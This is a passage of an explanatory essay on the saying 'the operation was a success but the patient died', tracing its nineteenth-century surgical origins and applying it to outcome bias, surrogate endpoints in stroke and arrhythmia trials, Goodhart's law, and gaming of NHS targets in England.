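# "The operation was a success but the patient died": a saying about reaching the wrong target

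## What the saying means and where it comes from

"The operation was a success, but the patient died" is an English saying about an action that meets its own standard but fails to achieve its purpose. It grew out of early nineteenth-century reports and jokes about surgeons, and people now apply it to wars, lawsuits, business and public policy. American newspapers were printing the older wording, "The operation was successful, but the patient died", by 1829.

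The surgeon's case involves two standards. The *local objective* is what people judge the action by directly, which here means taking off the limb cleanly, tying the arteries and closing the wound. The *purpose* is why the surgeon and the patient undertook the action, which here is the patient's survival. Meeting the local objective usually serves the purpose, and then nobody needs separate words for them. The saying applies when an action meets its local objective but fails to achieve its purpose.

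The saying works as a joke because "operation" can mean either the surgery itself or the whole attempt to save the patient. In the narrow sense, a surgeon can truthfully report a successful operation on someone who dies a week later. A listener who takes the word in the wide sense hears a contradiction, because the patient wasn't saved. The "but" adds to the absurdity by treating the death as an afterthought.

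Medical writers were arguing over these two senses when the saying was new. In March 1829 Alexander Montgomery, a Royal Navy surgeon at the civil hospital in Mauritius, operated on a patient with an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in the neck. The patient died four months later. Montgomery opened the body, found that the bulge had gone, and wrote that the dissection "satisfactorily proved the success of my operation". A journal printed his letter as *Operation for Carotid Aneurism* (1830), with a reviewer's rebuttal. The reviewer doubted that there had been an aneurysm at all, and argued that even if there had, the aim of surgery is to cure the patient and not merely to remove the diseased part. The rebuttal gives the example of a man who has a leg amputated because of a diseased ankle, recovers from the operation, and dies within months of lung abscesses. The reviewer wrote that this operation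 succeeded as regards the joint but was unsuccessful "in the extended and liberal sense of the term", and blamed the confusion on a division of labour in which the surgeon and the physician each pick out one part of a case and lose sight of the whole.

### An older relative in Molière

Long before 1829, comic writers were mocking doctors who cared more about correct procedure than about the patient's survival. In Molière's *L'Amour médecin* (1665), a father summons four physicians to treat his daughter, whose only complaint is that she wants to marry. Two of them, Macroton and Bahys, propose enemas and syrups, then purging and bleeding. Macroton concedes that she may still die, but consoles the father that she will have died in due form. Bahys agrees that it is better to die by the rules than to recover against them.

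In an earlier scene, Tomès, one of the quarrelling pair, boasts that he once held up an urgent consultation because the doctors were not following the proper order. The patient died while they argued. Tomès reasons that a dead man is only a dead man, but a neglected formality harms the whole profession.

These doctors go further than the surgeon in the saying, who at least thinks the operation succeeded. They say openly that the rules matter more to them than the cure. A fifth doctor, Filerin, comes closer to the later joke when he urges his colleagues to take credit for recoveries and blame nature for their blunders. The play shows that the complaint is old, but nothing known links it to the English wording.

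### Why surgeons said it in earnest

Surgeons in the early nineteenth century assigned credit and blame somewhat as Filerin did, though with better reasons. Until ether came into use in 1846, they operated on conscious patients, and they had no reliable protection against infection until antiseptic methods spread from the late 1860s. They could control the cutting, the speed and the bleeding, but many of the deaths came days or weeks later, from causes nobody understood.

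Surgeons amputated at the hip joint only when death was otherwise inevitable, according to Kaufman and Wakelin (2004), in *Amputation through the hip joint during the pre-anaesthetic era*. James Syme, a lecturer on anatomy in Edinburgh, performed the operation in September 1823 on a youth of about nineteen with long-standing disease of the thigh bone. Robert Liston, another Edinburgh surgeon, pressed on the arteries while Syme cut. By Syme's account, the cutting took a minute at most. So many vessels then bled at once that it seemed impossible to close them all, but ten or twelve ligatures stopped the bleeding within a few minutes. The wound looked well on the third day, and the youth's appetite, sleep and pulse improved. About a month after the operation, fluid began to collect in his abdomen, and he died. The dissection showed a diseased liver and a greatly enlarged spleen.

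*Surgery*, a notice in an English medical review of March 1824, told this story with admiration and concluded, "we consider the operation as perfectly successful". The reviewer added that no human power could have controlled the outcome. The reviewer meant, without irony, that Syme had done all a surgeon could do and that something else had killed the patient.

Other writers also distinguished the operation from the cause of death. An 1821 review, *Transactions of the Association of the Fellows and Licentiates*, attributed failed hip amputations more to the patients' constitutions or circumstances than to the shock of the operation. In *Case of Tumor Originating in the Fauces*, a surgeon described losing a patient to erysipelas, a skin infection, when the wound had almost healed. He attributed the death to "an accident" and not to a necessary consequence of the operation, although there were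 other cases of erysipelas in the building and he had been attending another patient who died. A modern reader would suspect that he carried the infection to this patient.

Surgeons also underestimated how often their patients died. The French surgeon Malgaigne served with the insurgent army in the Polish campaign of 1831 and expected to save at least three in four of his amputees. *Statistics of the Results of the Capital Operations in the Hospitals*, a notice by Clymer from 1842, recounts that when Malgaigne reached Warsaw and Plock and asked after them, he was always told they had died. American surgeons were similarly surprised. The reviewer of *Statistical Account of the Cases of Amputation Performed at the Pennsylvania Hospital* (1840) admitted to having thought the deaths after major amputations insignificant until surgeons began to count them.

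*Anesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery* reports one collection of 987 thigh amputations, of which 435 were fatal, and Malgaigne's figures for Paris, where 126 of 201 patients died. Hip amputation was deadlier still. *Notes on the Surgery of the War in the Crimea* cites 26 recoveries in 84 cases up to 1846, and adds that all ten hip amputations in the British army in the Crimea ended in death. A surgeon who called an operation "successful" only if the patient survived would seldom have used the word for a hip amputation. It was natural, if convenient, for surgeons to use it when the patient left the table alive with the bleeding stopped. Whether the joke is fair to such a surgeon depends on what the surgeon could have known and done.

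### From news item to stock joke

By the summer of 1829, people were ridiculing this way of talking. On 12 June the Paris surgeon Guillaume Dupuytren tied an artery near the shoulder of a labourer with an aneurysm, before a large audience at the Hôtel Dieu hospital. The *Lancette française*, a medical newspaper, celebrated with "Il opère, il réussit" (he operates, he succeeds). The labourer died on the eighth day. An English notice of the case, *Hôtel Dieu* (1829), remarked that nobody could doubt the operation, but that its success was "rather a matter of dispute". Some French journalists had already insisted that the operation did not cause the death. The exchange expresses the saying's idea in different words.

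The *Savannah Georgian*, a newspaper in the American state of Georgia, printed the words on 29 August 1829. This is the earliest example in *The operation was successful, but the patient died*, an online collection of dated citations. Under the heading "A successful operation!", the editor reprinted another newspaper's report that Liston had amputated at the hip joint in Edinburgh about two months before. The report ends with the sentence "The operation was successful, but the patient died!"

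The heading shows that someone in Savannah already found the line absurd. The original writer may have meant it as plain news, much as the reviewer of 1824 had meant the praise of Syme. If so, the saying began as a line that an editor quoted for readers to laugh at. Either the original writer or the editor could have added the exclamation mark at the end. The newspaper gives neither the patient's illness nor the cause of death, and it is unclear whether any medical journal reported Liston's case.

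Daumier's 1837 lithograph *Clinique du Docteur Robert-Macaire*, which appeared in the French satirical newspaper *Le Charivari*, shows Robert Macaire, a fictional swindler who takes up one profession after another, as a doctor addressing his students. He tells them that they have just seen a supposedly impossible operation succeed perfectly. When a student objects that the patient is dead, Macaire answers that it doesn't matter, because she would be far more dead without the operation. Daumier drew the print but did not write the caption.

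Macaire's answer parodies a defence that surgeons made seriously. Syme's reviewer had stressed that the youth's "destruction seemed inevitable" without an operation, and if that was true, Syme risked little by trying. Macaire makes the same argument about a patient who has already died, where it fails because the patient could not be any more dead.

Americans soon used the saying outside medicine. John Rockwell, a congressman from Connecticut, used it in a speech that the *Daily National Intelligencer* of Washington printed on 3 July 1846. He was criticizing a cabinet secretary's remedies for the country's economic troubles, which he compared to the methods of Dr Sangrado, a physician in Lesage's novel *Gil Blas* who bleeds his patients to death. Rockwell predicted that people might one day say of the country, "in the language of the doctor", that the operation was successful but the patient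 died. He evidently expected his audience to know the phrase as something doctors say. Political and legal writers have used it in the same way ever since.

In 1884 the *Journal of Comparative Medicine and Surgery*, a veterinary periodical, printed the sentence in quotation marks after the single word "Operation". Sincere uses continued alongside the joke. *Operation Was Successful* (Mullins, 2005), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, collects several from newspaper archives. The *New York Times* reported in 1880 that a successful operation had failed to bring a wounded man back to consciousness, and in 1894 that a Mr Wall could not rally from the shock of one. In March 1894 the *Washington Post* remarked that a layman who hears from the doctor that the operation was entirely successful but the patient died "usually says nothing, but looks despondent".

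In July 1904, the *Post* also reprinted a Chicago paper's joke that applies the saying to a strike rather than to surgery. A hungry-looking man explains that he is out of work because of a strike. His questioner assumes that the strikers lost. The man says they won, but the employers gradually discharged everyone who had gone on strike. "I see," says the other, and repeats the saying. The strikers achieved their local objective, winning the strike, but not its purpose, a decent living from the job.

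In 1931 the *Psychoanalytic Review* already called the saying an "old quip". It also repeated a sceptic's adaptation, in which the analysis succeeds but the patient commits suicide.

### Unknown origins and doubtful stories

The oldest printing found so far is from 1829, but the saying may well be older, since the Savannah editor was copying another newspaper. The wording is also so close to ordinary surgical reporting that several people could have come up with it independently, and no evidence points to a particular author. German has a shorter equivalent, *Operation gelungen, Patient tot* ("operation successful, patient dead"), whose early history is unclear.

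One story attributes a similar remark to Abraham Lincoln. In *second thoughts on Nkinis*, another message to the dialect society's list, Landau (2004) recalled reading that Lincoln visited a hospital during the American Civil War and heard doctors discussing a procedure they had just performed, possibly an amputation. In that account, Lincoln asked whether the patient had survived. Landau could not remember the source. Even if the story is true, it cannot be the origin of the saying, because the war began more than thirty years after the Savannah printing.

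The hip amputation of 1829 can be confused with a popular tale about Liston, who became famous for speed. In the tale, one of his operations kills three people. He cuts through his assistant's fingers and slashes a spectator's coat. The patient and the assistant die of gangrene, and the spectator dies soon afterwards. Witherspoon (2025), in *A ‘300 per cent mortality rate’ for one surgery*, notes that no primary source supports any of this. The tale has no documented connection with the 1829 amputation, and nobody in it claims the operation was a success.

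## When the saying is a fair criticism and when it is hindsight

People who use the saying usually mean it as a criticism. The criticism rests on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. The action met its local objective.
2. Someone undertook it for a purpose.
3. The purpose failed.
4. So the success counts for little.

The saying is harmless if it means only that a clean amputation is worth little to a patient who dies a week later, because nobody wants an amputation for its own sake. But listeners usually also take it to mean that the surgeon chose badly or that the operation itself is a bad one, and neither claim follows from a single death.

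For one thing, the odds may have favored the operation. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man of 55 whose heart condition causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from the operation itself. Assuming survivors live to 70 on average, a hundred such men would have about 1,380 years left in total if they all had the operation, and 1,000 if none did. The eight who died from the operation would have received the same advice, based on the same evidence, as the 92 who survived.

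The patient may also have been dying anyway. Syme's reviewer argued this seriously, and Daumier's doctor argued it absurdly. But a surgeon can offer this defence after any death, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the operation.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey used the heart case to study *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their instructions were to rate the thinking behind each decision. The list included the heart case with both endings, placed far apart. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the decision himself,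 the averages were 1.00 and 0.75.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave a man who passed up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 a rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Some students may have thought that results should count, so in a further experiment Baron and Hershey analysed only the ratings of students who said they shouldn't. They also told the students that the physician did not carry out the procedure and had no control over who did. The bias shrank to about 3 points on the 60-point scale, but it remained, and it also affected the students' predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.

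In the last experiment, the more sensible decision had the worse outcome. Students read about a classmate who drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Switching makes more sense after a loss, since the losing card is evidence that the first deck is a poor one. Yet 12 of the 29 students who read that the classmate lost both times became less willing to let that person choose for them, compared with 1 of the 29 who read about two wins.

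These were small samples of students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online, none of whom compared the two endings of the same case. As expected, it found a stronger bias, because many of the original students had remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is legitimate evidence when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Someone who hears only that the operation succeeded and the patient died is in this position. The death is a good reason to ask what the odds were and what else the surgeon could have done. If the answers support the decision to operate, it is then unfair to hold the death against the surgeon.

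### The ancient defence of the doctor

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle who worked around AD 200, argued that medicine and carpentry should be judged differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, he held that a carpenter with the right tools and materials can build a house by following definite steps, so a failure means the carpenter made an error, whereas a doctor can do everything right and still lose the patient to chance. Alexander called medicine a *stochastic* art, from a Greek word for aiming. Its task is to try everything possible to cure the patient, though success is not wholly in the doctor's power.

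The idea goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that a doctor can properly treat even patients who cannot recover. Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, adds that a patient may recover in spite of the doctor's mistakes, so recovery doesn't prove that the treatment was good. He also cites the philosopher Gisela Striker's observation that the joke about the successful operation depends on this possible mismatch between treatment and outcome.

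In Alexander's view, a good doctor isn't to blame for bad luck, but that doesn't make the performance valuable in itself. Klein notes that practicing medicine is valuable because health is. Cicero's *On Ends* contrasts medicine with dancing, where the end is the performance itself, and the surgeon in the joke wrongly judges the operation by its performance alone.

The view also leaves open whether the treatment works. Alexander has in mind a treatment that usually restores health, though chance sometimes prevents it. But a doctor who bled a feverish patient by the best rules of the day could also honestly claim to have done everything possible. If bleeding does nothing for a fever, following those rules perfectly brought the patient no closer to a cure. Someone at the bedside couldn't tell this from bad luck, because in both cases the doctor followed the rules and the patient died.

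### Testing the link between objective and purpose

Researchers can tell these two situations apart with a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison group. With enough patients, the groups will be alike on average in everything except the treatment, so bad luck should affect both about equally. The comparison group also shows what happens to similar patients without the treatment, which a single case can't show. If the treatment meets its local objective in nearly everyone but the treated patients do no better than the comparison group, meeting the objective probably doesn't serve the purpose, or serves it too little to make up for the treatment's harm.

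Researchers have tested a brain operation called extracranial-intracranial (EC/IC) bypass in this way several times. Some strokes happen because an artery supplying the brain is narrow or blocked. In the bypass, a surgeon joins a scalp artery to one on the surface of the brain so that blood can flow around the obstruction. The neurosurgeon Yaşargil first performed it in 1967, and other surgeons adopted it because they reasonably expected more blood flow to mean fewer strokes.

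*Failure of Extracranial-Intracranial Arterial Bypass to Reduce the Risk of Ischemic Stroke* (EC/IC Bypass Study Group, 1985) reported a trial of 1,377 patients who had recently had strokes or warning symptoms. The patients were randomly assigned, 714 to the best medical care and 663 to the same care plus the operation. The surgeons did their part well. After surgery, 96% of the grafts were open, and only 0.6% of the surgical patients died within 30 days. But over an average follow-up of nearly five years, strokes were more frequent and came earlier in the surgical group. The researchers divided the patients by the location and type of their obstruction and found no group that benefited.

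The four-step argument works here because data from hundreds of patients and a comparison group now support its third step. The open grafts did little good. The saying is a fair criticism of the operation, but not of a surgeon who performed it in 1980, when the theory was plausible and nobody had run a large trial.

### The surgeons' objection

Critics objected that the trial had not singled out the patients most likely to benefit. When one artery to the brain closes, others can often supply enough blood, and in that case a bypass has little to offer. The trial had not measured blood flow, so it could have mixed a few patients who needed the operation with many who didn't.

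*Extracranial-Intracranial Bypass Surgery for Stroke Prevention in Hemodynamic Cerebral Ischemia* (Powers, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) reports the Carotid Occlusion Surgery Study (COSS), which tested this objection. Brain tissue that is short of blood extracts a larger share of the oxygen from the blood it gets, and a PET scan can measure that share. The researchers admitted only patients with a completely blocked carotid artery whose oxygen extraction was at least 13% higher on the blocked side than on the other. They assigned 97 patients to surgery and 98 to medical treatment alone.

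The operation again met its local objective. At 30 days, 98% of the grafts were open, and 96% were open at the last follow-up. The average ratio of oxygen extraction between the two sides fell from 1.258 to 1.109, below the level required for entry to the trial. Yet after two years, 21.0% of the surgical group and 22.7% of the medical group had had a stroke or death that counted towards the main result, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the first 30 days, 14.3% of the surgical group had a stroke on the affected side, against 2.0% of the medical group.

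Defenders of the bypass criticised this trial too. In *The Carotid and Middle cerebral artery Occlusion Surgery Study (CMOSS)*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2016) argued that COSS had relaxed its requirements for surgeons in order to recruit enough centres, and that better surgeons would have caused fewer early strokes. Powers and colleagues had found no significant link between how a surgeon qualified for the trial and the rate of early strokes, but they had few strokes to analyse.

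The critics also complained that COSS had stopped early. It ended when an interim analysis put the chance of showing a benefit below a preset limit. The researchers later found an error in that analysis, and the corrected figure would not have triggered the stopping rule. But for the remaining patients, the rule used the stroke rates predicted before the trial. Using the rates observed, Powers and colleagues estimated the chance of a significant benefit at only 2%.

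CMOSS, a trial run at 13 centres in China, was designed to address the complaint about skill. Each surgeon needed a record of at least 15 consecutive bypasses, with more than 95% of grafts open and a rate of stroke and death around the operation below 10%. *Extracranial-Intracranial Bypass and Risk of Stroke and Death* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that, among 324 patients, the main outcome occurred in 8.6% of the surgical group and 12.3% of the medical group, which was still not a significant difference.

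The timing of the strokes and deaths that made up each trial's main result helps to explain why surgery did not help overall:

| Trial and group | Patients | First 30 days | Later, up to two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSS, surgery | 97 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| COSS, medical treatment only | 98 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| CMOSS, surgery | 161 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| CMOSS, medical treatment only | 163 | 3 | 16 | 19 |

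In COSS, the surgical group had 12 more events than the medical group in the first month and 12 fewer afterwards, so the totals were the same. In CMOSS, the surgical group had 7 more at first and 13 fewer later, or 6 fewer overall, a difference that could easily be chance. The theory behind the operation was partly right, because patients who came through surgery without a stroke seemed better protected, but the operation itself caused strokes.

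Medical treatment had also improved. The COSS researchers had expected 40% of the medical group to reach the main outcome, based on a 1990s study of similar patients, and the CMOSS researchers had expected 28%. The actual rates were 22.7% and 12.3%, so surgery had much less to prevent.

The argument over bypass surgery continues. Liqun Jiao, one of the CMOSS investigators, told The Hospitalist that they were disappointed, but that the data suggested a possible benefit for some patients, including those with a blocked middle cerebral artery. Tundra Space's *Extracranial-intracranial Bypass Surgery for Symptomatic Chronic Middle Cerebral Artery Occlusion* lists a follow-up trial, CMOSS-2, as recruiting such patients. An editorial quoted by MDedge called the results of the randomised trials "unimpressive" and recommended intensive medical treatment first.

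COSS and CMOSS each specified in advance which patients should benefit and then tested that prediction. Without such tests, narrowing the claim after each failure could become a way of never admitting defeat. Evidence without a comparison group is much weaker. Abdelgadir, Haskell-Mendoza and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting flow augmentation bypass for cerebrovascular atherosclerotic vaso-occlusive disease*, describe 20 patients who had a bypass after drug treatment had failed. Every graft stayed open and only one patient had a stroke. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many would have had strokes without surgery, and in COSS a similar estimate, based on past patients, proved far too high. It can therefore be hasty to credit or blame an operation just because its patients lived or died.

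Sometimes a graft does harm because it works. *Postoperative watershed shift induced ischemic stroke after direct revascularization surgery* reviews 158 bypass patients whose grafts all stayed open. Three had strokes on the third day after surgery. Before the operation, each had a severely narrowed carotid artery that still carried some blood. The graft took over the supply to the middle cerebral artery, and the flow through the carotid then dropped. This mechanism can't account for the early strokes in COSS, where the carotid was already completely blocked.

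### Better heartbeats, more deaths

An open graft is a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory or physical result that doctors use in place of what matters to the patient, such as survival. Surrogates are useful because they appear quickly and in nearly every patient, while strokes and deaths may take years to accumulate. A surrogate is misleading when improving it doesn't improve the outcome it stands for.

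One example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. CAST tested whether they did. The researchers first gave the drugs to every candidate, and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The treatment could therefore meet its local objective in everyone in the comparison.

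In April 1989 the researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo to disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that too because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

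Extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart without being what kills the patient. If so, suppressing them doesn't remove the danger. That would explain why the drugs failed to help, but not why they did harm. The final report on encainide and flecainide said the mechanism was still unknown.

A doctor in ordinary practice would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. At the rates in the trial, a doctor with 25 such patients would have seen about two die in ten months on the drugs and about one without them. The patients already had heart disease and their recordings had improved, so the doctor would have had little reason to blame the drugs. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were no more common on the drugs, so they would not have alerted the doctor either.

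The surgeons in these trials kept the grafts open, and the heart doctors suppressed the extra beats, because they believed this would help their patients, not to game a measure. Their mistake was in the theory that linked the objective to the purpose, and it would have misled them even if nobody had been measuring their performance. In the usual cases of Goodhart's law, by contrast, pressure to improve a measure makes it less informative. Greater skill or honesty would not have saved the patients in CAST, because the drugs were already suppressing the extra beats as the doctors intended.

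## Targets in management and policy, and Goodhart's law

Outside medicine, people can rarely run a trial to test whether an action served its purpose. Someone who applies the saying to a war or a court ruling is usually taking a side in an argument, as the congressman was in 1846.

### Modern uses of the saying

The saying kept its medical use. On 22 December 1967, the Portland newspaper the *Oregonian* called it "a cruel joke" in an editorial headed "Milestone Case". The editorial, which appears in the online collection *The operation was successful, but the patient died*, was presumably about Louis Washkansky, the first person to receive a transplanted human heart, who had died the day before.

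The collection also quotes a letter about the Vietnam War to Margaret Chase Smith, a US senator from Maine. The letter appears in Crouse's *Dear Senator Smith*, which gathers letters about the war from 1967 to 1971. The writer doubted that the United States could win militarily, and thought that even a victory would be "a variation of the old saw". Victory was the local objective, and the purpose was presumably the one President Johnson's administration gave for the war, an independent South Vietnam. The administration denied that the war was failing that purpose, and the public was deeply divided. The writer's prediction about victory was never tested, because the United States left without winning.

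Justice Antonin Scalia used the saying to open his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). In 1989 members of Congress objected that federal arts money was supporting offensive work, including a photograph of a crucifix in urine. In 1990 Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts, which awards the grants, to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. Four performance artists challenged the provision as a violation of free speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, upheld it, largely because the endowment had to consider decency but didn't have to refuse anyone.

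Scalia also voted to uphold the provision, but complained that the majority had done so "by gutting it". In his view, the majority achieved the local objective of saving the law but defeated its purpose, which was to make it harder for offensive art to win grants. O'Connor argued that Congress had instead wanted to reform the endowment's procedures and head off harsher proposals, and on that view the ruling did not defeat the law's purpose. Justice David Souter, the only dissenter, agreed with Scalia about what Congress wanted but considered the provision unconstitutional. He also doubted that the majority's reading would make it harmless. The endowment said it could comply simply by appointing people of varied backgrounds to its review panels. Souter replied that if this worked, the panels would still screen out offending art.

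In March 2014, as coalition forces were leaving Afghanistan, Jonathan Whittall of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) published an article also titled *The operation was successful, but the patient died*. Whittall accused the coalition and its allies of advertising the growth of health services while ignoring people who couldn't use them. The local objective was to expand services, and the purpose was for sick people to get care. MSF's *Between Rhetoric and Reality* gives the evidence, from interviews with more than 800 patients at hospitals in four provinces. One in five had lost a relative or close friend in the past year because they couldn't get medical care. In Khost and Kabul, Whittall added, about half had borrowed money or sold possessions to pay for treatment during a recent illness.

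Official accounts emphasised the achievements, and Whittall conceded that there had "undeniably" been progress since 2002. The interviews show that many people still went without care, but they do not show whether access was better or worse than before. They also leave out everyone who never reached a hospital. Whittall's evidence therefore indicates that the purpose was only partly achieved, and "the patient died" is too strong a description of that result.

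Nobody is likely to object when speakers apply the saying to themselves. The jazz clarinettist Buddy DeFranco used it about one of his records, which got some musicians and critics to listen but sold terribly.

### Well-run projects and successful projects

Project managers make a similar distinction. In a 1988 article on measuring project success, de Wit separated the success of a project from the success of its management. Managers succeed if they deliver on time, within budget and to the agreed quality, but the project succeeds only if it achieves its wider objectives. A company can build a factory on schedule and then find that nobody wants its products. De Wit also doubted that anyone could measure a project's success objectively, because owners, contractors and users want different things from it.

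The Sydney Opera House is an example of the reverse of the saying. The original plan was to finish it in 1963 for about 7 million Australian dollars, but it opened in 1973 and cost 102 million. By the usual tests of project management this was a disaster, yet the building became a symbol of Australia, and UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2007.

Even the judgement that the building succeeded depends on which purpose one chooses. It exceeded expectations as a landmark but has been a compromise as an opera house. The planners had intended the largest hall for both opera and concerts, but it became a concert hall, and opera moved to a smaller hall with a cramped stage and orchestra pit. Excusing the original estimates because the building turned out well would be outcome bias again, this time in the planners' favour.

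Budgets and deadlines are popular tests because anyone can check them. It is much harder to check whether a hospital makes people healthier, so managers and governments often choose a proxy, such as a waiting time or a survival rate, and reward or punish people according to the result.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Governments had noticed that some financial statistics moved together and hoped to control one by controlling another. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target,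 it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's version is easier to remember, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote only of a tendency, whereas Strathern's sentence, read literally, means that any measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Neither version explains how this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each has a medical counterpart, although their own examples don't come from hospitals.

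*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. In the simplest model, the measure M is the true goal G plus a random error:

M = G + error

Anyone who selects the highest values of M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors. Suppose a hospital promotes surgeons who had no deaths last year. A surgeon whose patients each face a 2% risk of dying has about a 13% chance of performing 100 operations without a death. Some of the promoted surgeons will therefore be no better than their colleagues, even if everyone is honest.

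*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values of a measure so extreme that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary hospitals, shorter stays may indicate efficient care. But if a hospital's stays are very short, it may be sending patients home too soon, or many of them may be dying shortly after they arrive.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure, or something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. In CAST, for example, once doctors used drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, a recording with few of them no longer indicated a lower risk of sudden death.

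*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. A reward or a threat can create such a party. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports an example from England, where hospitals had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of deciding to admit them. Some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in the hallways and counting them as beds.

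Goodhart's law thus requires a measure and some pressure on it, while the saying requires only a gap between a local objective and a purpose. Three of the cases fit the saying but not Goodhart's law. Nobody was ranking Syme when he amputated at the hip, and Scalia's complaint involved no measurement. In the bypass trials, an open graft remained a reliable sign that blood could flow through it, but the surgery itself caused strokes. CAST fits the saying, and it also fits Goodhart's law if one accepts the broad causal variant. It doesn't fit Strathern's version, because nobody had set the doctors a target.

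Goodhart's law can also apply where the saying doesn't. If a hospital exaggerates a real improvement, its figures become less trustworthy even though patients are better off than before. Something like this seems to have happened in England.

### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

From 2001 the Department of Health published annual star ratings for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England. Each rating summarised performance against about 50 targets, but a few key ones mattered most. A poor rating brought public embarrassment, and managers could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

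Reported performance improved fast. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. From April to June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using A&E. The threat of a bad rating apparently also improved reported ambulance response times, which a target alone had not done. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only about 40%. After the target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70% in that time by the end of the year.

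Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, so they provide a rough comparison group. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waiting times in those three countries had generally not improved. The countries differed from England in other ways, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole English improvement to general progress.

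Much of the English data came from the trusts under assessment, and nobody audited it systematically. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually as the minutes pass, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that staff had changed the times of slightly late arrivals to bring them within the limit. Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

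Some hospitals also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances to answer new calls. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in A&E in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had.

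That survey also gives some evidence of real progress. Two years earlier, only 69% of patients had reported spending less than four hours there. Patients' memories are imperfect, but no manager's career depended on their answers. Waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the official figures suggest. The pressure to meet the target made the measure less accurate, as Goodhart's law predicts, but patients benefited, so it would be unfair to apply the saying here.

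In other cases it would be fair. Because family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, many patients couldn't book any further ahead, as a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, during the 2005 election campaign. At one major hospital, staff met a target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, according to a parliamentary committee. This case fits both the saying and Goodhart's law, because the hospital harmed patients it was supposed to treat by the way it met its target.

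Bevan and Hood's companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, explains why such cases are hard to spot. When a trust reports that it has met a target, four things may have happened:

- The trust is doing well in every respect.
- It has met the target by neglecting something that nobody measures.
- It has met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.
- It has missed the target and manipulated the figures.

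Neither the government nor the public can tell from the report alone which case applies. The saying is a fair criticism in the two middle cases, but it gives too much credit in the last, where the "operation" also failed and someone altered the record.

Bevan and Hood don't claim to know how much of the overall improvement was genuine. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the trusts examined. These findings cast doubt on the reported improvement, but they don't show that most trusts cheated.

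### A one-year survival rate in Newark

The English targets mostly concerned speed, which is only a rough guide to good care. Survival can become a local objective too, as it did at a transplant programme in New Jersey, even though it is what patients usually want from an operation.

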